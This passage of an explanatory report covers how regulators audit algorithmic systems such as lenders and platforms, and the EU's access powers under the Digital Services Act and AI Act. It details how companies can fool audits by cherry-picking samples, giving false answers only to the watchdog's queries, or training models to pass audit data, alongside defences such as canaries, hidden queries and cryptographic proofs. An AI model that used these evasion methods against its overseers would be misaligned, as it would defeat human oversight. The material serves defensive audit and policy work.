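| Income above $50,000 (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (a second dataset) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With a sample of one record in ten, the company could reach the legal ratio undetected in three of seven cases. Two of those models were already fairly close to it. The third, for bank account fraud, went from a very poor ratio to a perfect one. Only about 1% of the people in that dataset had a positive outcome, so adding or removing a handful of them changed the ratio greatly while the sample hardly changed. A lender that approves almost everyone would be in a similar position if the watchdog compared refusals instead of approvals.

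Doubling the sample made cheating harder in every case, though the same three models could still just reach 0.8. For the other four, the tests kept the company well below the limit.

These results depend on some generous assumptions about the company's ability to cheat. The company knew which tests the authority would use, and it could draw a hundred samples and submit the best one that passed. The authority also had the full dataset for comparison, but with that it could calculate the true ratio without judging a sample. The study is therefore most useful as an argument about who picks the records. If a watchdog draws its own random sample, the company can't choose which rows to submit, although it could still falsify the records.

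### Honest answers from a model that will not last

A platform can also answer truthfully throughout the test and then switch to a model that gives the same answers on the applications the watchdog has already sent but treats everyone else differently. Resending those applications would not reveal the switch.

In 2024 Godinot and colleagues illustrated the danger with a lookup table, which stores a list of approved applicants and refuses everyone else. In one example, there are 1,000 possible applicants and the table has room for 500 approvals. Even if the watchdog asks about the 300 most informative applicants, the parity gap among all 1,000 could still lie anywhere in a range about 100 percentage points wide. No lender would use a lookup table, but the most flexible machine-learning models can memorise answers in much the same way.

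Whether a company would choose a flexible model for this purpose depends on how much accuracy it would lose. For each type of model they tested, Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate version with the one that was hardest to audit. On their three datasets, the loss was mostly below 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students. For a lender, a 1% loss could still mean a noticeable number of bad loans.

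In the same experiments, however, the versions that predicted best on the two larger datasets were also fairly easy to audit, because a model that memorises too much usually predicts new cases badly. A lender that cares only about predicting defaults would therefore tend to choose a model that leaves it little room to cheat.

The small loss of accuracy comes from choosing a flexible kind of model and training it honestly. The researchers did not measure how accurate the model would be after the company had retrained it to repeat the audited answers and treat the two groups as differently as possible. A lender that approved nearly everyone on one side of the river and nearly no one on the other would lose money on bad loans and turn away good customers. A dishonest lender would be more likely to want to restore a gap of eight points than to create one of eighty, and a flexible model would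 make the smaller gap easy to restore.

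## How false answers can be detected or made harder

The most direct way for a watchdog to catch a false answer is to compare it with what ordinary users receive, some of which the watchdog can collect by scraping. But Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, proved that scraped data can verify every answer from an API only if the watchdog doesn't need the API for its audit.

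### What public data can verify

To check an answer, the watchdog works out from scraped data what an honest API would have returned and compares the two. If it can do this for every query in the audit, it can calculate the parity gap from the answers it worked out and does not need the API. It follows that if the watchdog does need the API, there is at least one answer in the audit that it cannot check.

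An API may save the watchdog a lot of work even if the watchdog could manage without it. If one API answer summarises 80 web pages, the watchdog would have to scrape all 80 to replace it.

A simulation by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggests that checking a few of an API's answers can be very effective against false ones. They conclude that a regulator who needs an API "can only blindly trust" it. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out checking every answer but not checking some.

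In one simulation, a video platform has 1,000 creators and pays a third of them 10 cents a view and the rest 1 cent. The API returns each creator's total views and earnings, and the website shows each video's views and pay rate. The regulator requires that the more popular of two creators earn more at least 80% of the time. The true figure is 77.6%. To hide the shortfall, the platform understates the earnings of a fifth of the better-paid creators in its API responses.

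The regulator has about 200 queries. It uses 46% of them to measure pay through the API alone, and the rest to check API answers against the website. This split gives it a 10% margin of error and a 96% chance of finding at least one inconsistency.

That success depends on checks that use few queries. The platform gives false answers for about one creator in fifteen, so a 96% chance of catching at least one takes roughly 47 checks. The remaining 108 queries cover that many only if most checks need a single video. One video can be enough in the simulation because each creator has one rate of pay and the website displays it. Real video sites don't tell viewers what a creator earns per view.

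A rough check can still expose a large violation. In another experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used US census records and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The API takes a person's sex as an input, but the website takes only a first name. The regulator guesses the person's sex from that name and is right 69% of the time. In the API's answers, one sex gets favourable predictions at 25% of the other's rate. In the website's answers, using the guessed sexes, the figure is 36%. Both are far below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. But wrong guesses mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so this method would miss a violation close to the limit.

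The lender's watchdog can also check some answers but not all. It can't scrape loan decisions, but it can ask real applicants about theirs. Suppose 50 people from the complaining districts whom the lender has refused let the watchdog send their details through the interface. In the test described earlier, the lender needed 150 false approvals among the 2,300 applications from those districts that it would really refuse. If it spreads them evenly, each volunteer has a 6.5% chance of getting a false approval, and there is a 97% chance that at least one does. If the watchdog picked 50 applicants at random from both sides of the river, that chance would be only 53%, because the lender has no reason to lie about most of them.

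Fifty volunteers are too few to measure the parity gap, so the watchdog still needs the interface. But they make it risky for the lender to lie there, because the watchdog can submit their details and compare the answers with the decisions they received. This comparison assumes that the lender gave the volunteers its real decisions and doesn't recognise their details when the watchdog submits them. It may well recognise them, since it refused the volunteers recently.

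### Reference data that the platform has not seen

A watchdog that can't find out what users receive may still be able to recognise a good answer. For example, it could send a social network's moderation system posts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. If the answers contain more mistakes than a competent system should make, the platform may be falsifying them.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that checking a platform's answers against reference data works only while that data is secret. A platform that knows which sets of answers the watchdog would accept as plausible can send one that is also fair and pass both checks. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the watchdog could have declared the platform unfair without sending any queries. A dishonest platform can therefore pass an audit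 that relies on a public dataset.

If the data is secret, the platform's best strategy is to change as few of its true answers as possible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculated the chance of catching the platform, treating every plausible model as equally likely. The chance depends on how many mistakes the watchdog tolerates and how large a gap the correct answers contain. If they contain no gap, the chance is zero, because removing the gap from the platform's answers also brings them closer to the correct ones.

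The method fails when the lender has the least excuse to discriminate. If people in the districts that complained repay as reliably as people across the river, the lender's false approvals will look like good decisions to the watchdog.

The researchers tested the idea on census data from Minnesota, where models predicted who had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted traits such as whether the person was smiling. They faked audit answers using four standard techniques meant for repairing unfair models. The simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all the unfairness in their models.

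They then increased the audit set from 100 queries to 5,000 and set the tolerated error rate to that of their most accurate model. For smiling, a platform could no longer hide any gap. In the other three cases, it could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor sent. Smiling is easy to judge, so competent models make similar numbers of mistakes and a few extra ones stand out. Loan defaults are much harder to predict. The lender's 150 false approvals could change its error rate over 10,000 answers by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the error rates of two honest lenders could easily differ by more than that.

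### Hiding which inputs count

A platform that knows exactly which inputs the watchdog will count needs very few false answers to pass. In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol that hides this information from the platform.

1. The watchdog and the lender agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 applications.
2. The lender runs all 2,000 through its system and stores the answers in a table. It sends the watchdog a digest, a short code calculated from the whole table. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it commits the lender to them, because the watchdog can detect any later change.
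3. The watchdog secretly picks 400 of the candidates at random and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it wants.
4. The watchdog calculates the parity gap from the 400 answers. It also looks at its canaries, the test inputs whose true answers it already knows.

The watchdog retrieves an answer using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. In its simplest form, the watchdog sends an encrypted one for the answer it wants and an encrypted zero for every other answer in the table. The lender can't read these numbers, but the encryption still lets it multiply each answer by its number and add up the results. The unwanted answers are all multiplied by zero, so the total is an encrypted copy of the wanted answer, which only the watchdog can decrypt.

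Retrieving an answer takes little time and data. With a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, a retrieval took about a thousandth of a second and 8 kibibytes of traffic. With a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These times exclude the one-off preparation of the table. The lender doesn't have to change its model but must run every candidate through it.

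Canaries turn a lie into a detectable event. Let *k* be the number of canaries, *n* the number of answers the platform gives, and *m* the number it falsifies. Let *q* be the chance that the platform fails to recognise a canary as one. If the false answers fall evenly across the inputs, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

Suppose the watchdog has five canaries, *q* is 80%, and the two groups are the same size. The platform's gap is one percentage point above the legal limit. In an open test of 400 inputs, the platform can hide the excess with two false answers, and the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵, or about 2%.

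In a hidden test, the platform has to falsify answers across all 2,000 candidates. It also has to overcorrect, because the watchdog's random sample may happen to show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole. Let *d* be the true gap among the candidates, *η* the legal limit, and *δ* the risk of failing that the platform accepts. Let *n*ₘᵢₙ and *N*ₘᵢₙ be the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the platform can pass with probability 1 − *δ* by falsifying

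*m* = (|*d*| − *η* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers. For 95% certainty, the square root comes to 0.209, and *m* is (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or 220 after rounding up. That is 11% of the candidates, and the chance of detection rises to about 37%.

The improvement depends on how sure the platform wants to be of passing. If it accepts a 50% chance, it only has to reduce the gap among the candidates to the legal limit, since about half of all random samples will then fall below it. This takes ten false answers out of 2,000, the same fraction as two out of 400, so the chance of detection is back to 2%.

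A careful platform would also need fewer than 220 false answers, because the formula has to hold in the worst case. If the platform approves about half of each group, random sampling typically moves the gap by 4.5 points, and 84 false answers would be enough for 95% certainty.

| Test | What the platform wants | False answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 400 inputs | To be certain of passing | 2 of 400 | 2% |
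| Hidden, 2,000 candidates | 95% certainty, by the formula | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |
| Hidden, 2,000 candidates | 95% certainty, by the typical sampling error | 84 of 2,000 | 16% |
| Hidden, 2,000 candidates | Even odds | 10 of 2,000 | 2% |

Either way of getting 95% certainty also requires the law to tolerate a fairly large gap. By the formula, the platform has to push the gap among the candidates 21 points below the limit, which it can't do if the limit is five points. At that limit, the best it can do is remove its six-point gap completely. This takes 60 false answers, with an 11% chance of detection, and the platform still fails about one test in four. An honest platform with no gap would fail just as often, so a sample of 400 is too small to enforce a five-point limit this strictly.

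Even so, hiding the sample makes lies less effective, a benefit the detection figures don't measure. In the open test, two lies guarantee a pass. In the hidden test, an honest platform with the same one-point excess would pass about 41% of the time by luck, and ten lies would raise this only to 50%. If the watchdog repeated the hidden test every month with new candidates, a platform that told ten lies each time would have about one chance in 4,000 of passing all twelve tests in a year.

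Godinot and colleagues also compared open and hidden tests on the three datasets described earlier. The company tries to hide half its gap and wants an 80% chance of passing. The hidden sample was half of each candidate set. This table shows the results with 50 canaries.

| Decision and groups compared | False answers, open test | False answers, hidden test | Detection, open | Detection, hidden |
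|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In the researchers' comparison, hiding the sample seems to roughly double the chance of detection when that chance is small, because they assumed that the company would then remove its whole gap instead of half, which takes twice the share of false answers. They assumed this because, by their formula, the company couldn't reach 80% certainty in any of the cases they tried. A company that removed only half the gap would face about the same risk of detection as in the open test and have about even odds of passing.

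The lender's watchdog would probably gain more from adding and improving canaries than from hiding the sample. The 50 refused volunteers are canaries, and with *q* at 80% they would catch the lender about 93% of the time even in an open test. Godinot and colleagues suggest that watchdogs could also pay a crowd to label canaries. But these labels show what the answer should be, which may differ from what the platform tells its users, so a mismatch could be an honest mistake. A mismatch with a real customer's decision is evidence that the platform treats the watchdog differently.

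The protocol can't protect people outside the candidate set. Since the lender sees every candidate, it could treat all 2,000 fairly and go on refusing everyone else. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design in which the watchdog sends encrypted applications and the lender's system processes them without decrypting them. This would remove the need for a candidate set, but running a whole model on encrypted data is slow and often requires redesigning the model.

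### Proving that the answers come from the real model

The lender may also falsify its table of answers before it commits to them. Preventing this would require the lender to prove that the answers come from the model it uses for its customers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

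The lender first commits to its model by publishing a digest of it. During the audit, it proves that this model meets the legal standard on the watchdog's inputs. From then on, it sends each customer a decision along with a proof that the same model produced it. A lender that used another model for its customers couldn't produce those proofs. However, either the customer's software or the watchdog has to check them. The commitment also has to cover everything that affects the decision, including the pass mark and any fraud filter.

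A system called ZkAudit extends this to training. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the company commits to its training data as well as its model, and proves that training on this data produced the model. Auditors can later ask the company to calculate almost anything about the data and the model, and to prove each result.

Proofs have become practical for simple fairness tests. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved the parity gap of a model on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022. One large calculation would have overflowed, so they split the applications into 32 batches and proved each one in under four seconds. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full set of test data. They didn't attach proofs to decisions about customers, and their software couldn't yet handle models built from boosted decision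 trees.

Uddin and colleagues found an extreme placeholder code in the mortgage data that distorted both the proofs and the parity gap. They fixed the problem by publishing exact rules for cleaning the data. Without such rules, a lender could have left the code in and produced a valid proof, even though the number it proved was meaningless.

A company can also cheat if it sees the audit data before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this by building training data so that a model trained on it in the normal way would pass the audit and fail elsewhere. One such model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Every proof was valid, and standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data showed nothing suspicious. Six of the nine published proof systems they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable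 to this attack. The remedy is to make the company commit to its model first and then test the model on data the company has never seen. In the hidden-query protocol, the lender could likewise commit to its model before the two sides agree on candidates.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The lender runs its model inside a protected part of a chip, and the chip certifies which program ran. Uddin and colleagues note that the model runs at nearly normal speed, but the watchdog has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. They consider the choice a matter of policy.

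None of these methods helps if the auditor is dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a case in which a platform colludes with an auditor, who feeds false answers into a correct calculation. The proposed defence compares auditors' new reports with their own earlier ones, so that honest auditors who study unusual cases don't come under suspicion.

### Records and penalties

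Stored records are simpler than proofs and let the watchdog check answers later. If the lender has to keep every version of its system, the watchdog can choose a past test and supervise a rerun of all 10,000 applications on the stored version. The 150 false approvals would then appear as refusals.

The lender could still alter its records before the rerun. The watchdog could detect this if the lender sent it a digest of each day's records, calculated partly from the previous day's digest, because changing an old entry would change every digest from that day on. This chain of digests would cost almost nothing to run. Uddin and colleagues include a similar chain for models, data and tests in their design, though they didn't build it. The chain can show only that nobody has changed the records since the lender wrote them. To check whether the records were true in the first place, the watchdog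 could ask a random sample of customers for their decision letters and compare the two.

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that US agencies be able to require such records, including records of models a company trained but never used. It also proposes that the law forbid companies from evading, discouraging or corrupting black-box tests. Penalties would include fines, new monitoring duties, reorganisation of the company and sanctions against individual executives.

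The fine needed to deter lying depends on the chance of detection. Suppose lying is worth 1 million to the lender, and the only penalty is a fine. If the chance of detection is 2%, the fine must exceed 50 million to make lying unprofitable. At 37%, about 2.7 million is enough, and at 93%, about 1.1 million. A watchdog with 50 good canaries can therefore deter the lender with a fine that a court might impose.

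Whistleblowers also make detection more likely, because an employee who knows an answer is false can report it without any statistics. Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit legal protection for people who reveal that a company has deliberately withheld or misrepresented information that an agency required. A whistleblower could also supply evidence of intent, which a mismatch between two answers can't.

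If the law requires a lender to keep each version of its system for five years, a watchdog can punish the lender for a missing version without proving intent. The penalty would have to be heavy, or a lender that had lied might delete the evidence and pay a smaller fine than the one for lying.

Severe penalties for false answers may also push companies towards manipulation that is easier to defend. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a company that edits its model's parameters after training and calls this "post-processing", or trains many models, picks the one that suits it and calls this "model search". The company's answers to the watchdog are true because it uses the manipulated model. Queries can still measure how that model treats people, but they can't show the tampering. An auditor with the code and training data would find the edited parameters, but even retraining the model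 wouldn't reveal that the company had picked it from many others.

For companies that have already deceived a monitor, Cohen and colleagues suggest a kind of probation called full reproducibility. The company would have to preserve all the data, code and settings the agency needs to recreate its system and get exactly the same answers. This can take a lot of storage and staff time and may rule out some ways of building a system, so Cohen and colleagues would limit it to these companies and to systems where mistakes could be catastrophic, such as power grids and voting machines.

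## Access to platform algorithms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand a large platform's data, enter its offices, question its staff and order it to give them access to its algorithms. It does not expressly let them send those algorithms test inputs, so whether they may do so depends on how broadly one reads a few phrases in the Act.

The act would not cover the lender, because it applies only to services that carry or store material supplied by other people. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) names X, TikTok, Booking.com and Zalando among the designated companies.

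The European Commission, the EU's executive body, shares the work of enforcing the Digital Services Act with a national regulator in each member state, called the Digital Services Coordinator. A platform's home coordinator, the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, can demand data from the platform. For most very large platforms, the home coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

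### What the act lets each body demand

These are the main powers in the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published.

| Article | Who may ask | For what | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40(1) | The Commission or the home coordinator | Data needed to monitor and assess compliance with the act | The request must give reasons and a reasonable deadline, and the regulator may not use the data for anything else |
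| 40(3) | The Commission or the home coordinator | An explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of the platform's algorithms | The same limit on purpose |
| 40(4) | Researchers, through the home coordinator | Data for research on systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or minors | The coordinator vets the researchers, and the platform can propose changes |
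| 40(12) | Researchers, directly from the platform | Data that is already public on the platform, in real time where possible | Researchers must disclose their funding, have no commercial interests, protect the data and show that they need it |
| 69 | The Commission | Entry to premises, copies of records, and access to IT systems and algorithms | Officials need a written authorisation or a formal decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision |
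| 72 | The Commission | Access to databases and algorithms, explanations of them, and the preservation of documents | Only for monitoring compliance, under a duty of professional secrecy |

According to the act's preamble, a regulator may use Article 40(1) to request data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of systems that moderate content, recommend posts or target adverts. Where appropriate, it may also request training data and the algorithms themselves. It could therefore obtain the results of an experiment in which a platform had shown some users fewer angry posts. It should not use the power to find out whether a particular user has broken another law.

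Under Article 40(7), the platform must supply the data through an appropriate interface specified in the request, such as an online database or an API. The regulator can therefore insist on a working connection even if the platform would rather send a spreadsheet. The Commission must also promote voluntary technical standards for these interfaces. Without them, a regulator might have to write a different program to read each platform's data.

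Inspection is the most forceful of the powers. Officials can seal premises, question staff and bring outside experts. If the platform resists, they can ask the national police for help. A national judge can check that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary.

Article 72 gives the Commission access to algorithms without a visit. The Commission can use either power before it opens a formal case, so it does not first need proof of a breach from other sources.

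### The demand for X's APIs

The Commission came closest to using an audit interface in its case against X, which it opened in December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it took three further steps to investigate X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings* reprints the announcement.

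1. X had to hand over internal documents about the recommender system, including any recent changes to it, by 15 February.
2. X had to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms until 31 December 2025, unless the investigation finished sooner.
3. The Commission asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, for "direct fact-finding on content moderation and virality of accounts".

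The timing was delicate because Elon Musk, who owns X, had been supporting far-right candidates in the coming German election, and critics had accused him of manipulating the algorithm to favour certain accounts. Armangau reports in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that a Commission spokesperson denied any political motive but said the investigation could help to monitor "the systems around all these events".

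X's commercial APIs give paying customers automated access to posts and accounts. The Commission could use them to record how far each politician's posts spread and to notice when a post disappeared, but not to run the algorithm. If one politician's posts reached ten times as many people as another's, the algorithm might have promoted them, or readers might have shared them more. To distinguish these causes, the Commission would want to describe an invented user to the recommender system and see which posts it recommended. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the Commission could do this.

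The retention order makes the API data more useful because the Commission needs a record of when X changed its ranking to know which weeks to compare. If X's documents showed a change on 3 March, for example, the Commission could compare the reach of the same accounts in the weeks before and after. This is weaker evidence than a paired test, because a big news story in the same week could also affect the accounts' reach.

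A commercial API also makes falsified data easier to detect than a channel built for the regulator would. X could recognise the Commission's access key and falsify the data it returned, but the Commission could compare that data with what X returns to other customers who buy similar access.

### What came of the case

The Commission has not published what it learned through the APIs. It did not mention them when it fined X in December 2025 or accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026. This secrecy is common in cases under the act. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which examined the X case soon after the API demand, calls enforcement "substantially opaque" because few documents on the methods, sources and results of investigations are public.

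The European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the act. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three grounds for the fine.

- X's blue tick deceived users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were.
- X's public database of adverts was slow to use, and it left out what an advert was about and which company had paid for it.
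- X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from scraping public data, and its procedure for giving them access put unnecessary barriers in their way.

The Commission's fine against X is not evidence that access to algorithms works. None of the three accusations behind it concerns the recommender system, and the Commission had made all three in July 2024, six months before it asked for the APIs. Anyone could check much of the case by reading X's terms and trying to use its advert database.

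The part of the case that did need such access continued. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its 2023 investigation to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems in general (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A new investigation concerns Grok, an AI tool built into X that people had used to make sexual images of real women and children. The act requires X to assess and reduce such risks (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission wants to know whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

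X's plan to comply with the December decision covers the advert database and researchers' access. The Commission accepted it in July 2026, although the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national coordinators, had judged it insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.

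The regulator and the researchers therefore got different things from the case.

| Date | What X has to provide | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Internal documents on the recommender system | The Commission |
| January 2025 | Preserved records of changes to its algorithms | The Commission |
| January 2025 | Access to some commercial APIs | The Commission |
| July 2026 | Public data free of charge, with faster screening of applications | Eligible researchers |
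| July 2026 | Terms of service that do not ban them from scraping public data | Eligible researchers |
| July 2026 | A better advert database, with its own API | Everyone |

The change to the terms of service may be the most useful for testing. Researchers who scrape a platform can check what it tells a regulator, and the platform won't know beforehand which posts they will look at. But the promise covers only public data and only researchers X accepts as eligible.

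### Researchers' access in practice

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) notes that, before the act, researchers who wanted non-public data depended on platforms' voluntary schemes. Article 40(4) replaces this with a legal procedure, whose detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

1. The researcher applies to the platform's home coordinator, or to the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on.
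2. The home coordinator decides whether the researcher qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need this data to study a systemic risk or a platform's response to one.
3. If they qualify, the coordinator sends the platform a request that specifies the data, the interface and the deadline.
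4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It also has to propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator decides within another 15 days.

As written, this is a strong right. The preamble adds that a platform's commercial interests should not be grounds for refusing data that the research needs. The platform can provide sensitive data in a secure "data vault".

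By mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after the detailed rules took effect, the coordinators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Many applications under Article 40 had failed or were still under review.

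The delay arose at the second step, where coordinators send researchers through several rounds of questions before they consider approving an application. Researchers need a data management plan, a formal privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards. They have to apply separately for each platform, so a comparison of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube takes three applications. The Irish coordinator makes the final decision on most applications.

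No application had passed, so platforms had not yet had to answer a request for non-public data under this procedure. The short deadlines in steps 4 and 5 were untested, and it is too early to tell how often platforms will object. The caution is understandable, because a single leak of users' private data could discredit the whole scheme. But a year's wait makes the procedure useless for studying an algorithm that changes every few weeks, unless the platform has kept the old versions.

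Researchers also have to request data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Without a list of variables like the one Rotterdam gave journalists, a researcher has to guess what a platform records about its users and may spend months in review over a request for the wrong data.

Access to public data under Article 40(12) works better, but unevenly. Platforms disagree about which data counts as public, their application procedures vary widely, and some are slow to reply. Data from a research API may also have gaps, as TikTok's did. Platforms have also been restricting access for reasons unrelated to research. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) links the restrictions to competition over AI, since platforms do not want rival developers to train models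 on their data for free.

### What the designation of ChatGPT changes

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, because it now searches the web to answer many questions. OpenAI did not contest the designation. The extra duties begin at the end of December. OpenAI will then have to assess the service's risks, open internal data to vetted researchers, publish a database of its adverts and submit to yearly audits by a firm it chooses (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

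Testers need less help with ChatGPT than with a lender, because anyone can type in a question and read the answer. But they cannot see what other people ask, which web pages the system considered and rejected, or how often its memory of earlier conversations changes an answer. The Commission will be able to request such data under Article 40(1). Researchers can apply for it once they have passed the same vetting process, which had approved nobody by September.

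The Commission will also be able to ask OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT's algorithms work. The text of Article 40(3) that the Council published in 2022 required only platforms to give such explanations, but the version in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, on the website of the compliance company Prighter, includes search engines.

Adverts are a harder case. OpenAI began showing them in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where they want their adverts to appear. If OpenAI had to publish these, anyone could check whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about illness. But the act requires platforms to disclose how an advert targets groups of people, and OpenAI might argue that hints target conversations instead. A watchdog could hold thousands of invented conversations about symptoms and record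 the adverts that appear, but it still would not know what the advertisers had asked for.

The act also requires very large services to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to judge someone's characteristics or interests. ChatGPT users can turn off memory, but Olaizola Rosenblat points out that the system still uses whatever they revealed earlier in the same conversation, such as their job, health or politics. A watchdog could easily measure how much these details change the answers, but it could not call the result a breach until someone had decided whether the rule applies within a single conversation.

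### Whether the powers include a right to run tests

Vetted researchers have no right under the Digital Services Act to test platform algorithms. Article 40(4) gives them access to data, and a platform can object that it does not have the data they want. That objection would be true if they asked which posts a feed would show an invented user, because the selection does not exist until somebody runs the test. Researchers can still use test accounts, but Article 40(12) may not protect them, because it covers publicly accessible data and a personalised feed that only one logged-in account can see is arguably not public.

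A home coordinator is in a slightly better position, because the act does not give platforms the same formal ground for objecting to a regulator's request and the coordinator can specify an API. Article 40 still entitles the coordinator only to data and explanations, and a platform could argue that "data" covers only what the platform already holds.

The Commission has the strongest claim to test a platform's algorithms. Article 72 allows it to take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance and to order access to algorithms. Reading an algorithm's code often does not reveal what it will do, so access without permission to run it would be of little use. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to help and order the platform to keep the records needed for a later rerun. However, the act's detailed list of what officials may do during an inspection, such as copying books and sealing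 rooms, does not include sending test inputs. The broader reading, that Article 72 permits testing, seems more convincing because the article does not limit the Commission to a fixed list of actions, but a platform could challenge it in the Court of Justice.

The Commission has had little need to settle the question, because it can often prove a breach from documents. The act mainly requires platforms to assess risks and take reasonable steps against them, and the Commission can show that a platform has failed to do so without measuring its algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the evidence for its December 2026 preliminary finding over scam adverts. The list includes outside evidence, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, but no test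 through an interface.

In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described how the feed recommends more of whatever a user engages with, even if that is a stream of videos about sadness or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. That suggests they had reached no similar finding about X, almost two years after asking for access to its APIs.

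Tests would suit the TikTok case. The Commission could give the recommender system pairs of invented users who differ only in how many sad videos they have watched, and count the sad videos it shows each user next. It could repeat the test after TikTok had changed the feed to see whether the remedy worked, which documents alone cannot establish. For now, the preliminary finding rests partly on TikTok's own risk assessments, in which the company had identified some of the problems. The Commission's investigators concluded that TikTok had failed to analyse those risks properly or guard against them, but the company can still contest this before any final decision.

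If the Commission did order a test, the penalties for refusing would be fairly weak. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act's main duties, but at most 1% for disobeying an order under Article 72. It can also charge daily penalties to force a platform to answer a formal information request or admit inspectors, but not to enforce an Article 72 order. It could instead order an inspection and demand access to the algorithms there.

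The maximum fine for a false answer to an information request is also 1%. Suppose a platform would be fined the full 6% for a breach if it told the truth, 7% in total if it lied and the Commission found out, and nothing if the lie went undiscovered. Lying would then be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 86%.

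## Access to AI systems and models under the EU AI Act and before release

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the lender, but the Digital Services Act does not. The AI Act treats software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems for hiring, education and policing. The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A national market surveillance authority enforces these rules, and for lenders regulated under EU financial law, this is normally the country's financial supervisor.

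The supervisor can get some of the lender's data through an API. The European Commission can go further with the large models behind chatbots by testing them through an API.

### Data, documents and code

Article 74(12) gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation, the training data the model learned from, the validation data developers used to compare versions, and the testing data they held back to measure its accuracy. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the provider may have to supply all this through an API or another remote tool. The authority may take only what it needs for its work.

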